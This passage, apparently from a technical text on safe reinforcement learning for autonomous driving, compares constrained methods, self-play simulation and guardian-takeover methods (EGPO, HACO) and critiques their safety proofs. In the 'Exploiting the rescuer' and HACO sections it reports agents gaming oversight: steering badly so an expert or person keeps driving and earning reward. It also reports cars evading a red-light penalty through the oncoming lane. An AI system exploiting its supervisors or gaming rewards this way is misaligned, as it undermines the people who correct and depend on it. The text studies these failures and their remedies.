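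CPO recalculates the penalty for a crash at every update, so old errors don't build up in it. In Achiam and colleagues' robot tasks, it kept unsafe behavior close to the permitted limit, whereas a Lagrangian method often overshot. In one run, the Lagrangian method roughly satisfied the constraint until the four-legged robot learned to run. Violations then earned more reward, and the penalty multiplier couldn't rise quickly enough.

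CPO also comes with a proof, but the guarantee is weak for driving. The cost of the next policy is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_C is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, but they considered its steps too small to be practical. Nor has CPO's advantage held up everywhere. Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better.

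### Crashes during training

All of these methods limit the *expected* cost of a policy, so an agent can satisfy the constraint and still crash often. If the limit is one crash per drive and each drive lasts 500 steps, an agent that obeys the limit from the first step can still crash 2,000 times in a million steps. In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues used cost limits such as 50 per 1,000-step episode, and counted only the cost above the limit as a violation during training.

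A lower limit would permit fewer crashes but make the constraint harder to check. If the limit is one crash per 1,000 drives, a policy exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 drives without a crash, and a policy twice as dangerous has a 14% chance. Those 1,000 drives would take half a million steps and often fail to distinguish the two policies, and the computer would need such a measurement each time it adjusted the multiplier.

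If only crashes count toward the constraint, the agent has to crash before it can learn to avoid crashing. The multiplier usually starts at zero, and until the first collision nothing in the data distinguishes a near miss from ordinary driving. Starting with a high multiplier doesn't solve this. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 on their simplest robot, the robot satisfied the constraint but could lose much of its return.

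An engineer can reduce the problem by also penalizing near misses. Achiam and colleagues added to the cost function a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state, which nearly eliminated the remaining violations. But learning this estimate also requires examples of unsafe states. Unless someone supplies them, the agent has to enter unsafe states during training, so a safe final policy is not evidence that training was safe.

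### One million steps in MetaDrive

Li and colleagues trained three constrained methods and two reward-shaped ones for a million steps each, or about 28 hours of driving. They ran each method five times. In the table, ± is the standard deviation between runs, and the last column is calculated from the training crashes.

| Method | Test success rate | Crash cost per test drive | Training crashes | Steps per training crash |
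|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 0.73 | 2,760 ± 950 | 360 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.73 ± 0.29 | 0.72 | 1,840 ± 490 | 540 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 3.41 | 24,340 ± 3,560 | 41 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 1.18 | 11,640 ± 4,160 | 86 |
| CPO | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 1.71 | 4,360 ± 2,220 | 230 |

The constraint reduced training crashes by about a third with SAC and by half with PPO. The learning algorithm mattered more, as SAC-Lagrangian had 84% fewer training crashes than PPO-Lagrangian. SAC keeps old steps in a replay buffer and can learn from the same crash many times, whereas PPO soon discards its data and needs new crashes to learn from. Li and colleagues likewise suspect that PPO crashed more because it learns more slowly from its data.

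The constraint did not clearly make the finished SAC agent safer. With or without it, the agent crashed about 0.7 times per test drive, which is below the limit of 1. A Lagrangian method isn't designed to reduce crashes further once they are under the limit, because its multiplier then falls. Unconstrained PPO was well above the limit, at 3.4 crashes per test drive, and the constraint reduced this to 1.2.

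The success rates vary too much between runs to rank the methods firmly. SAC-Lagrangian's standard deviation of 0.29 over five runs gives a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the gap by which it trails reward-shaped SAC. CPO's standard deviation exceeds its mean, so the agent presumably learned to drive in some runs and hardly at all in others. CPO's moderate crash total is also weaker evidence of safe driving than it looks, because an agent that soon leaves the road has less time to hit anything.

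All five methods depend on the hand-written reward and cost that the simulator supplies at every step. The agent in Li and colleagues' takeover session received neither. It had about 30 training crashes in 30,000 steps, roughly a sixtieth of SAC-Lagrangian's total, but it crashed about half as often per step as SAC-Lagrangian. Most of the difference in total crashes comes from the length of the run, so the comparison depends heavily on how many steps the constrained methods needed.

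The constrained methods may have needed fewer than a million steps. In 2021, Peng and colleagues trained the same methods for about 200,000 steps, on 100 training scenes instead of 50. SAC-Lagrangian reached a success rate of 0.65 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.43, not far below their results after a million steps. The two papers report identical CPO results, including the spreads, so CPO's 0.21 may not come from a million-step run. On a single map, SAC-Lagrangian succeeded in 94% of tests after 185,000 steps, with a total training cost of about 450.

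Longer training can also produce much better results than those in the table. Peng and colleagues' stand-in expert, which had a success rate of 0.86, was itself a PPO-Lagrangian agent, trained for much longer with batches of 160,000 steps and extra penalties for dangerous actions.

### Simulated driving by the billion steps

One reply to these figures is that simulated crashes hurt nobody and simulated steps cost almost nothing. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GIGAFLOW, a simulator that represents the world as lists of positions, speeds and road edges instead of images. Training used *self-play*, in which one neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 at a time, and learned from all of their experiences.

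A full GIGAFLOW run took under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres and more than a trillion steps, counting each vehicle's steps separately. At the stated price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. GIGAFLOW produced 4.4 billion steps an hour, so the million steps of the MetaDrive comparison would take it less than a second.

The agent beat the previous best results on three independent benchmarks without using any human driving data. On one of them, Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the developers judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the agent's fault. In simulated traffic made up entirely of copies of itself, it averaged over three million kilometres between incidents. That figure is weak evidence of how it would drive among people, because the developers had set every driver to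 prioritise safety and had reduced the random disturbances.

The agent needed most of this experience. After 100 million steps, a hundred times the MetaDrive budget, the cars still left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they drove forward and avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes. Reliable merging at a bottleneck took 100 billion steps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues collected so much experience that their learning algorithm could skip up to 80% of the steps, those expected to improve the agent least.

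Two projects from 2026 follow the same approach. In one of them, *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) filled real street maps with roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator runs 1.3 million agent steps a second on a single GPU, and they explicitly accept lower sample efficiency in return for faster computation. The trained agent ranked first on both the standard test set of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, and InterPlan, which focuses on rare and difficult interactions.

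In a smaller project, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. Each trained for eight to ten days on one GPU. One gathered 630 years of driving (about 200 billion steps) and the other 57 years (about 18 billion). Both scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of CARLA routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. The network with less experience completed 84% of the route, compared with 56% for the other, but ran more red lights.

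Some of these failures came from the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane, and further training on the same reward would not have discouraged this. Sisask and colleagues attributed 16% of the red-light violations they reviewed to this manoeuvre, and most of the others to the two simulators' different definitions of running a red light.

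These three projects penalize crashes instead of keeping them under a limit as a constrained method would, and they vary the penalty between agents. In Sisask and colleagues' version, each car draws its own collision penalty at random and receives the value as an input, so some cars avoid collisions above all else while others largely ignore them. For testing, the researchers set the penalty to its maximum. GIGAFLOW works similarly. One network thus learns to drive under many different crash penalties, and an engineer can choose the penalty after training instead of searching for the right multiplier during it. This deliberately puts reckless drivers in the training traffic, which is acceptable only because the crashes are simulated.

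### When environment steps are scarce

A simulator step takes little computation when no images have to be rendered. Simulators that render realistic camera views run at tens of frames per second, according to Wu and colleagues. GIGAFLOW's cars could avoid collisions after a billion steps, which would take about a year at 30 frames per second. A trillion steps would take about a thousand years. Running many simulators in parallel would shorten the time but not reduce the total computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a fast simulator with camera-like views, but still uses a form of DAgger instead of reinforcement learning so that training takes fewer steps.

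Human-like driving is also hard to learn from simulated steps alone. *SPACeR* (2025) points out that agents trained only by self-play can develop habits that people find unpredictable. It proposes rewarding the agent for driving as a large model of human-like traffic would. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found their agent surprisingly human-like, but they tested it only in simulation and largely left out recognising objects from sensor data.

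A million steps would take 28 hours on a real car, which is tedious but feasible. SAC-Lagrangian crashed 1,840 times in that many training steps, which is too many for a real car. Crashes would therefore limit constrained methods on the road before driving time does, at least on tasks as small as MetaDrive's. If a task needs a billion steps, driving time would also be prohibitive, since one car would have to drive without a break for more than three years.

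Human supervision limits the number of steps even in a fast simulator, because the simulation has to run slowly enough for a person to follow the driving and react. An hour of supervision covers 36,000 steps, which GIGAFLOW generates in about 30 milliseconds.

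## A guardian that takes over, and the limit on its help

A trained neural network can supervise as fast as the simulator runs, so researchers can study how an agent learns from takeovers before asking a person to supervise for hours. Peng and colleagues did this in 2021 with Expert-Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO). In EGPO, a *guardian* watches the agent throughout training. It consists of an expert network that already drives well and a switch that decides at each step whether the car carries out the agent's action or the expert's. The agent is a SAC learner that earns reward for progress and for arriving. Its reward includes no penalty for crashes, so it learns about them mainly from the takeovers.

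### The switch

The expert's choices are partly random. In each state s it assigns every possible action a a density E(a | s), which is high for the actions it would probably take. The switch compares this density with a threshold η:

$$\hat a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } E(a \mid s) \ge \eta \\ a^E \sim E(\cdot \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here a is the agent's proposal, a^E is an action drawn from the expert, and â is the action the car carries out. Steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1, so the space of actions has an area of 4. Suppose the expert's choices in a bend follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both steering and acceleration. With η = 0.05, the agent may then choose any action within about 0.4 of the expert's most likely action, a disc with an area of about 0.5. If the agent proposes an action outside this disc, such as steering hard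 right when the expert would steer gently left, the car carries out the expert's action instead.

The threshold η sets how much the agent may try on its own. The expert never takes over when η is zero, which makes EGPO ordinary SAC, and does all the driving when η is high enough. Peng and colleagues found that performance fell as they raised η above 0.05.

The switch measures how unusual an action is for the expert, not how dangerous it is. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent stuck behind a slow car. If the expert is cautious and prefers to follow, the switch blocks every attempt to overtake, even when overtaking is safe.

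### Learning from two drivers

The computer stores the agent's steps and the expert's steps in replay buffers and trains the agent on both. SAC can use the expert's steps because it is off-policy. But where the expert always takes over, the buffers have no data on what the agent's own action would have led to. The value function still estimates that action's value, and if the estimate is too high, the agent may come to prefer the action.

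*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) calls this gap the *critic blind spot* ("critic" is another name for a learned value function). The paper compares several ways of using an expert on control tasks outside driving. One method always executed either the expert's action or the agent's, whichever had the higher estimated value. On a task where the expert was close to the best that SAC could achieve, this method ended slightly below SAC without an expert.

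EGPO deals with the gap by applying conservative Q-learning to the expert-driven steps:

$$L(Q) = \beta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B_E,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim B_E}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{B}\bigl[(y - Q(s,a))^2\bigr]$$

B_E contains the expert-driven steps, B contains all steps, and y is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Peng and colleagues set the weight β to 3. Suppose the expert brakes before a row of cones, where the agent would prefer to accelerate. The car has never accelerated there, but the value function gives accelerating 60 points and braking 40. The first part of the loss is then 3 × (60 − 40) = 60, and training reduces it by lowering the value of accelerating and raising that of braking. The second part ties the estimates to the rewards the car earned. Only this second part applies to steps that the agent drove,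 so the agent can still differ from the expert wherever the switch allows it.

### Exploiting the rescuer

An agent that earns reward while the expert drives can do well in training by driving badly. If it steers towards the edge of the road, the switch rejects the action, the expert drives on, and the agent keeps earning reward. The expert averaged a return of 392 per drive, far more than a beginner could earn alone. This is why the agent Peng and colleagues trained without a limit on takeovers steered towards the edge of the road. When tested without the expert, it left the road after earning 38 points and never reached its destination. The agent trained with the limit had a test success rate of 0.85.

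Peng and colleagues describe such an agent as deceiving the guardian, but the behaviour can arise without any plan or intention whenever training credits the agent with what the expert achieves. Li and colleagues saw the same result with a human guardian. Without a penalty for takeovers, their agent drove at the road's edge and completed no test drive.

EGPO limits takeovers the way constrained reinforcement learning limits crashes. The agent must maximise its return while keeping the expected number of expert-driven steps per drive below 20, and a multiplier λ sets the penalty for each such step. A second value function estimates how many expert-driven steps will follow an action, so the penalty also applies to actions that lead to a takeover later.

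An invented example shows how a penalty of λ points per expert-driven step removes the incentive to rely on the expert. Suppose a drive lasts 500 steps. An agent that always heads for the edge collects the expert's 390 points but uses 500 expert-driven steps. An agent that tries to drive collects 200 points and uses 20. At λ = 0, the first strategy scores 190 points more. At λ = 0.4, the first scores 190 and the second 192, and driving remains the better strategy at any higher penalty.

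Whether an agent exploits a rescuer also depends on its learning rule. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what happens when something outside the agent changes its actions. A method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward will exploit the changes if doing so increases the reward. Q-learning instead converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, because its update assumes that the agent's future choices will take effect. SAC's update makes a similar assumption, so the theory seems to predict that EGPO's agent would not need a limit. But convergence requires experience of all the available actions, and a guardian stops the agent from trying some of them. An agent that has never left the road has no data on how bad leaving it would be, which may be why EGPO's agent failed without the limit.

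A fixed penalty for each blocked action may not be enough either. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that learned a snake game with a shield, a program that blocks actions when their estimated risk is too high. Even when these agents lost 100 points for each blocked action in training, they played worse without the shield than agents that had never had one. One suggested cause is that the penalty comes some way before the collision it is meant to prevent, which makes the danger harder to learn.

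Other methods change what happens at a takeover or how long the protection lasts. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, let a backup driver rescue the agent but record the takeover as the end of the drive, with a reward of −1. The agent earns no reward from the backup's driving and doesn't learn from it, whereas EGPO uses it as a demonstration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes fading the shield out instead of switching it off suddenly, so that the agent begins to experience the results of forbidden actions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, adjust the takeover threshold to how safely the agent has driven recently and return control to the agent as it improves.

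### A bound on the danger during training

Peng and colleagues also proved a bound on how often the car gets into danger while the guardian is present. Assume that in every state the expert's chance of taking an unsafe action is at most ε. Let V̂ be the expected number of unsafe steps in a training drive, with later steps discounted by γ. Then

$$\hat V \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K\right)$$

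where K is the largest area that the permitted actions cover in any state. The term 1/η accounts for unsafe actions that the switch lets through. The term with K accounts for permitted actions that take the car somewhere the expert may fail later.

With ε = 0.00001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 0.5, an expert driving alone would have a risk of at most 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001. The bracket is 1 + 20 + 49.5 = 70.5, so the bound for training is about 0.07, some 70 times the expert's own bound. Sharing control with a beginner can therefore remove much of the expert's safety in the worst case, though 0.07 would still be a useful guarantee if the assumptions held.

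The first assumption is hard to satisfy. The expert in Peng and colleagues' experiments averaged a crash cost of 1.26 per drive. A drive takes roughly 480 steps at the agent's typical speed, so the expert's rate was about 0.0026 unsafe steps per step, or 260 times the rate in the example. The bound then rises to about 18, on a scale where being unsafe at every step would score 100. Even this figure is too low, because ε has to cover the worst state rather than the average one. If a crash is unavoidable in some state, ε is 1 and the bound rules nothing out.

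Agents do bring experts into such states. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined the moments before collisions caused by a camera-based driving agent in CARLA. They calculated where the car would go from each state if it followed the plan of an expert with near-perfect results on a standard benchmark. In about 30% of the states, the car would still have headed towards a collision. Some of these failures occurred because the expert kept to a fixed route and mostly responded to danger by braking. In others, the car may already have passed what Zhong and colleagues call the point of no return. The 30% applies only to states shortly before a crash, not to ordinary driving, but it shows that an expert's safety record on its own drives is weak evidence that it can rescue another agent.

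The bound also assumes that a takeover is instant. While a person is still reacting, the car carries out actions that the proof treats as blocked.

One step of the proof fails even with an ideal expert. The unsafe actions that the switch permits cover an area of at most ε/η, or 0.0002 in the example. Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent's chance of choosing one of them is also at most 0.0002. This follows only if the agent's action density never exceeds 1, but the density of a continuous policy can be much higher. It peaks at about 16 if the agent's steering and acceleration each have a standard deviation of 0.1. An almost deterministic agent could choose one of these unsafe actions at every step.

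Including the agent's peak density M repairs the bound. The second term becomes M/η. In the third term, 1 can replace K, because the agent's total probability of choosing a permitted action never exceeds 1. With M = 16, the bracket is 1 + 320 + 99 = 420 and the bound is 0.42 instead of 0.07. The bound keeps growing as the agent concentrates its choices on fewer actions, as usually happens during training.

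Both versions apply only while the guardian is present, so they don't limit how often the finished agent crashes when it drives alone. The agent that headed for the road's edge could satisfy them easily. Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished agent, driving without the backup, is about as safe as the backup driver if the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for their modified task. Their proof also requires the backup to be safe only from the start of a drive, not from every state. However, the agent may lose reward if the best policy for the original task would often have triggered a takeover.

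### Results with a trained expert

In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues trained EGPO for about 200,000 steps on 100 generated scenes, repeated the training with five random seeds, and tested each agent alone on 50 other scenes. They also removed or replaced one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Test success rate | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|
| Full EGPO | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 |
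| No limit on takeovers | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Limit without PID control | 0.67 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.40 |
| Switch based on distance rules | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.60 |
| No conservative loss | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.54 |
| No reward for driving | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.26 |
| The expert itself | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 1.26 ± 0.57 |

The limit on the expert's help matters most. How the computer adjusts the penalty for that help also matters, and the switch makes a large difference. In the version with distance rules, the expert took over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or to the road's edge. Peng and colleagues suggest that such rules miss many dangerous situations. The evidence for the conservative loss is weaker. Removing it lowered success by 0.05, which is close to the standard error of the difference with five runs, although Peng and colleagues also report that training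 was less stable without it.

The agent still reached 0.79 when its reward was always zero and it learned only from the expert's takeovers, so the takeovers contained most of what it needed to know. The method that Li and colleagues later built for human supervisors uses no reward.

SAC-Lagrangian reached 0.65 after about the same number of steps, but its training was far more dangerous, while the cost in EGPO's training drives stayed close to zero. However, EGPO's step count excludes the expert's training, in which a single batch was nearly as large as the whole EGPO run. The finished agent also arrived no more often than the expert that Peng and colleagues already had. EGPO therefore gains little as a way of producing a driver in simulation, except perhaps in safety. The agent's cost per test drive was less than half the expert's, though both figures varied widely. The experiment is more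 useful as preparation for supervision by a person, who needs no training runs in the simulator.

A person may also be a worse driver than the main experiment's expert. Peng and colleagues repeated the training with two earlier versions of the expert, which completed 60% and 30% of test drives. Weaker experts made training more dangerous and produced agents with lower returns. Peng and colleagues suspect that a poor expert takes over erratically and confuses the agent. Xue and colleagues later confirmed that weak experts limit EGPO's performance. They also found that EGPO's takeover rate stayed high because the expert steps in whenever the agent acts differently. They proposed comparing expected returns instead to decide when the expert should take over.

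### A person on a single map

Peng and colleagues also ran a small trial in which a person replaced both the expert and the switch. The person watched the agent drive on one map and took over with a paddle and a steering wheel.

| Method | Steps | Training cost | Test success rate | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO with a person | 15,000 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 185,000 | 452 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
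| PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | 285 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15,000, all human-driven | – | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The person's own success rate was 0.95 over 20 drives. EGPO came close to this with about a twelfth of SAC-Lagrangian's steps and about 6 training crashes instead of 452. It crashed less both because training was twelve times shorter and because crashes were about six times rarer per step. Takeovers also compare well with cloning, since the person drove for only a small part of EGPO's 15,000 steps but for all of the steps used to train the clone. However, Peng and colleagues don't report how many steps the person drove, and the person had to watch all 15,000, which takes 25 minutes at ten steps a second.

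The success rate of 0.90 has a spread of 0.30. That is exactly the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result that is "yes" nine times in ten, so it describes the variation between test drives. It doesn't measure how much the result would change with another training session or another supervisor. The gap between 0.90 and 0.94 is too small to show which method drives better.

A trial on one map also can't show whether the agent learned to drive in general or only on that road. The route was about 200 metres long, so 15,000 steps probably covered it around fifty times. Li and colleagues, who built MetaDrive, found that agents trained on a single map did much worse on others. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained on ten traffic scenarios caused collisions in 14% of tests, compared with 1% or less for agents trained on 50,000. SAC-Lagrangian's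 success rate was 0.94 on the single map but 0.65 in the main experiment, where the test roads were new. The trial has no matching figure for an agent trained by a person, so it doesn't show how much more supervision varied roads would require.

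## Learning from takeovers without a reward

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) extends the one-map trial to varied roads, with a person supervising an agent across 50 generated scenes. Li and colleagues developed it for the 50-minute session with the steering wheel and paddle. They removed EGPO's expert network and switch, because the person does both jobs, and also removed the reward. The agent learns only from when the person takes over, what the person then does, and which of the agent's own actions the person allows.

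Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a formula that rewards overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation with other drivers in the right proportions. They also had some reason to expect that takeovers would be enough to train the agent, because EGPO's agent had driven well without a reward. But reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, so HACO has to construct one from the takeovers.

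### A value that ranks two actions

That number is a *proxy value*, Q(s, a). While the person drives, the agent keeps proposing actions that the car ignores, so the computer can record two actions for the same state: the agent's proposal a_n and the person's action a_h. Training makes the proxy value higher for the person's action than for the agent's by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,I(s,a_n)\,\bigl(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

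where I is 1 if the person is driving and 0 otherwise. EGPO uses a similar loss to correct its estimates of a real return. In HACO this ranking is the only direct information about which actions are good.

The ranking covers only the states in which a person drove. To give values to the other steps, the computer also applies the usual value update with the reward left out. Let â be the action the car carried out and s′ the next state. The target is

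$$y = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\bigl[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_n(a' \mid s')\,\bigr]$$

and the full loss for the proxy value is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y - Q(s,\hat a)\bigr)^2 + I(s,a_n)\bigl(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

A step that leads to a state with a high proxy value also gets a high value, even if no one took over at that step.

HACO takes the term −α log π_n, an *entropy bonus*, from SAC. It favours agents that spread their choices over many actions. Li and colleagues include it because an agent that explores too little rarely reaches the states people prefer, so the high values of those states can't spread to earlier steps. The bonus also makes the car harder to supervise. Peng and colleagues later found that agents with random policies swerved back and forth, and supervisors struggled to react when a car suddenly headed for the roadside.

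Even without a reward, the agent has an incentive to rely on the person. On a human-driven step, the loss contains (y − q)² − q, where q is the value of the person's action. If the network could set q freely, the loss would be smallest at q = y + ½. The ranking term therefore has the same effect as a reward of ½ for each step the person drives, or more if the term has a larger weight, with no such bonus for steps the agent drives. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues gave the agent an explicit reward of 1 for each human-driven step, and it learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would keep driving.

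The rejected action's value has no such balancing point. The car never took that action, so the squared term doesn't apply to it, and the ranking term keeps pushing its value down. A neural network gives similar values to similar actions, which slows the fall but sets no definite limit.

### The cost of a takeover

HACO counters the incentive by charging the agent for takeovers. The cost depends on how far the agent's action points away from the person's:

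$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two actions, treated as arrows in a plane. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The computer applies the cost only at the first step of a takeover, because Li and colleagues regard the action at that step as the one the person objected to.

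A flat cost of 1 per takeover would be simpler, but it penalizes the wrong action when people react late. Suppose the car drifts left towards a row of cones, and the person needs half a second, or five steps, to respond. By the time the person takes over and steers right, the agent has already begun to steer right too, so a flat cost would penalize a correct action. Suppose each action lists steering first, as in MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, and negative values steer right. If the agent's action is (−0.4, 0.3) and the person's is (−0.6, 0.2), the cosine cost is only 0.05.

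Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two arrows and ignores their lengths, which gives some odd results:

| Agent's action | Person's action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steers right, accelerates (−0.5, 0.5) | Steers left, accelerates (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Steers slightly right, accelerates hard (−0.2, 0.8) | Steers slightly left, accelerates hard (0.2, 0.8) | 0.12 |
| Brakes gently (0, −0.1) | Brakes fully (0, −1.0) | 0 |
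| Accelerates gently (0, 0.1) | Brakes gently (0, −0.1) | 2 |

Opposite steering with equal acceleration has a cost of exactly 1 only when steering and acceleration are equally strong. When acceleration is high, steering the wrong way has a low cost. An agent that brakes at a tenth of the necessary strength has a cost of zero, even though it may be about to hit the car in front, yet a trivial disagreement between gentle acceleration and gentle braking has the maximum cost. The ranking term partly compensates by raising the value of full braking above that of gentle braking.

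Late takeovers remain a problem because the cosine cost avoids penalizing the agent's correction but also puts almost no penalty on the original mistake. In the example with the cones, that mistake came five steps before the takeover. *Res-HIL* (2026), a recent method for robot hands, instead spreads a penalty over several steps before each takeover, with the largest penalty on the last step.

### From takeover costs to a policy

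HACO's counterpart to EGPO's second value function, Q^int, estimates the total cost of takeovers still to come:

$$Q^{int}(s_t,a_t) = C(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi_n}\bigl[\,Q^{int}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\bigr]$$

HACO then trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q(s,a_n) - \alpha\log\pi_n(a_n \mid s) - Q^{int}(s,a_n)\,\bigr]$$

so the agent seeks actions with a high proxy value and a low expected takeover cost, while the entropy bonus keeps it from settling on one action too early.

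Unlike EGPO, HACO sets no limit on takeovers and subtracts the takeover value Q^int from the proxy value with a weight of 1. That weight may not be right, because the scale of the proxy values depends on the ranking term and is unrelated to the scale of the takeover cost. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reuses HACO's ranking, cosine cost and takeover value but gives the two value functions adjustable weights.

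In an example takeover with invented values, the car approaches a row of cones, and the agent proposes to accelerate straight ahead, (0, 0.5). The person presses the paddle, brakes and steers left, (0.4, −0.3). The car carries out the person's action, and the computer assigns the agent a cost of 1.6. It stores the state, both actions, the cost and the next state. The person drives for another 25 steps before handing the car back, and at each step the computer stores both actions but assigns no cost.

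The computer trains the networks on random batches of 1,024 stored steps. Suppose a batch contains the first step of this takeover, and the current proxy value is 2.0 for accelerating and 1.0 for the person's action. The ranking term lowers the first value and raises the second. If the takeover value at the next state is 0.5, the takeover value of accelerating moves towards 1.6 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 2.1.

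If the person's action, braking and steering left, has a takeover value of 0.5, its total score is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the takeover value of accelerating reaches 2.1, accelerating scores 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1. The policy therefore starts to favour the person's action even before the ranking has reversed the two proxy values. The estimate for accelerating is too favourable in one respect, because it is calculated as if a rescue always follows. The car never accelerated, so the stored next state is the one the person reached.

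### A safety bound with a slip in the proof

Li and colleagues adapt EGPO's bound on danger during training to a human supervisor. Let ε be the highest chance, in any state, that the person takes an unsafe action, κ the error rate for unsafe actions that the person fails to stop, and K′ the largest area of actions that the person permits. Multiplied out, the published bound on the discounted number of unsafe steps is

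$$\frac{\kappa+\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{K'\,\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The last line of the proof changes ε to ε² without justification. The line before it supports only a bound with ε. With ε and κ both at 0.001, γ = 0.99 and K′ = 0.5, the published formula gives about 0.2, and the corrected one gives about 5. The proof also repeats EGPO's mistake about the agent's action density, so even the corrected figure can be too low. The experiment is therefore better evidence of safety than the theorem.

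### Thirty thousand steps with a person

Li and colleagues ran the main experiment three times, with one person supervising each run. The person drove for about 14 of the 50 minutes on average and watched the rest. The takeover rate was 28% overall and fell during training. A more recent method by Cai and colleagues needed about 1,800 human-driven steps out of 10,000.

Li and colleagues tested the agent alone on 50 other scenes and compared it with agents from other methods:

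| Method | Training steps | Human-driven steps | Test success rate | Crash cost per test drive | Training crashes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.79 | 30 | 3 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 30,000 to 50,000 | 0.64 | 3.39 | 77 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 30,000 to 50,000 | 0.04 | 2.38 | 38 | 1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | 36,000 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 | – | 5 |
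| GAIL | 36,000 plus practice | 36,000 | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 4.42 | 3,700 | 5 |
| CQL | 36,000 | 36,000 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 6.82 | – | 5 |
| SAC, reward shaping | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 0.73 | 2,760 | 5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.73 ± 0.29 | 0.72 | 1,840 | 5 |

HACO matched the success rate of reward-shaped SAC with a thirty-third of the steps and about a ninetieth of the training crashes. Once trained, however, it crashed about as often per test drive as the two SAC agents, and five times as often as the person who recorded the demonstrations.

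The most informative comparison for HACO is with human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), because they also learn from takeovers. Both clone the person's corrections, and IWR gives them extra weight. Each started from 30,000 recorded steps, followed by four rounds of 5,000 steps of shared driving. Li and colleagues count all 50,000 steps as human effort, although the agent drove for part of the last 20,000. Even counting only the 30,000 recorded steps, a person drove more than three times as long for IWR as for HACO, and IWR's agent still arrived less often and crashed four times as often.

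This is good evidence that HACO as a whole uses human driving better, but it does not show which part is responsible. HACO updates its agent throughout the drive, so the person always corrects the latest version. The two cloning methods retrained their agents only once every 5,000 steps, or about eight minutes of driving. Each cloning method also had only one run, so the variation between runs around IWR's 0.64 is unknown.

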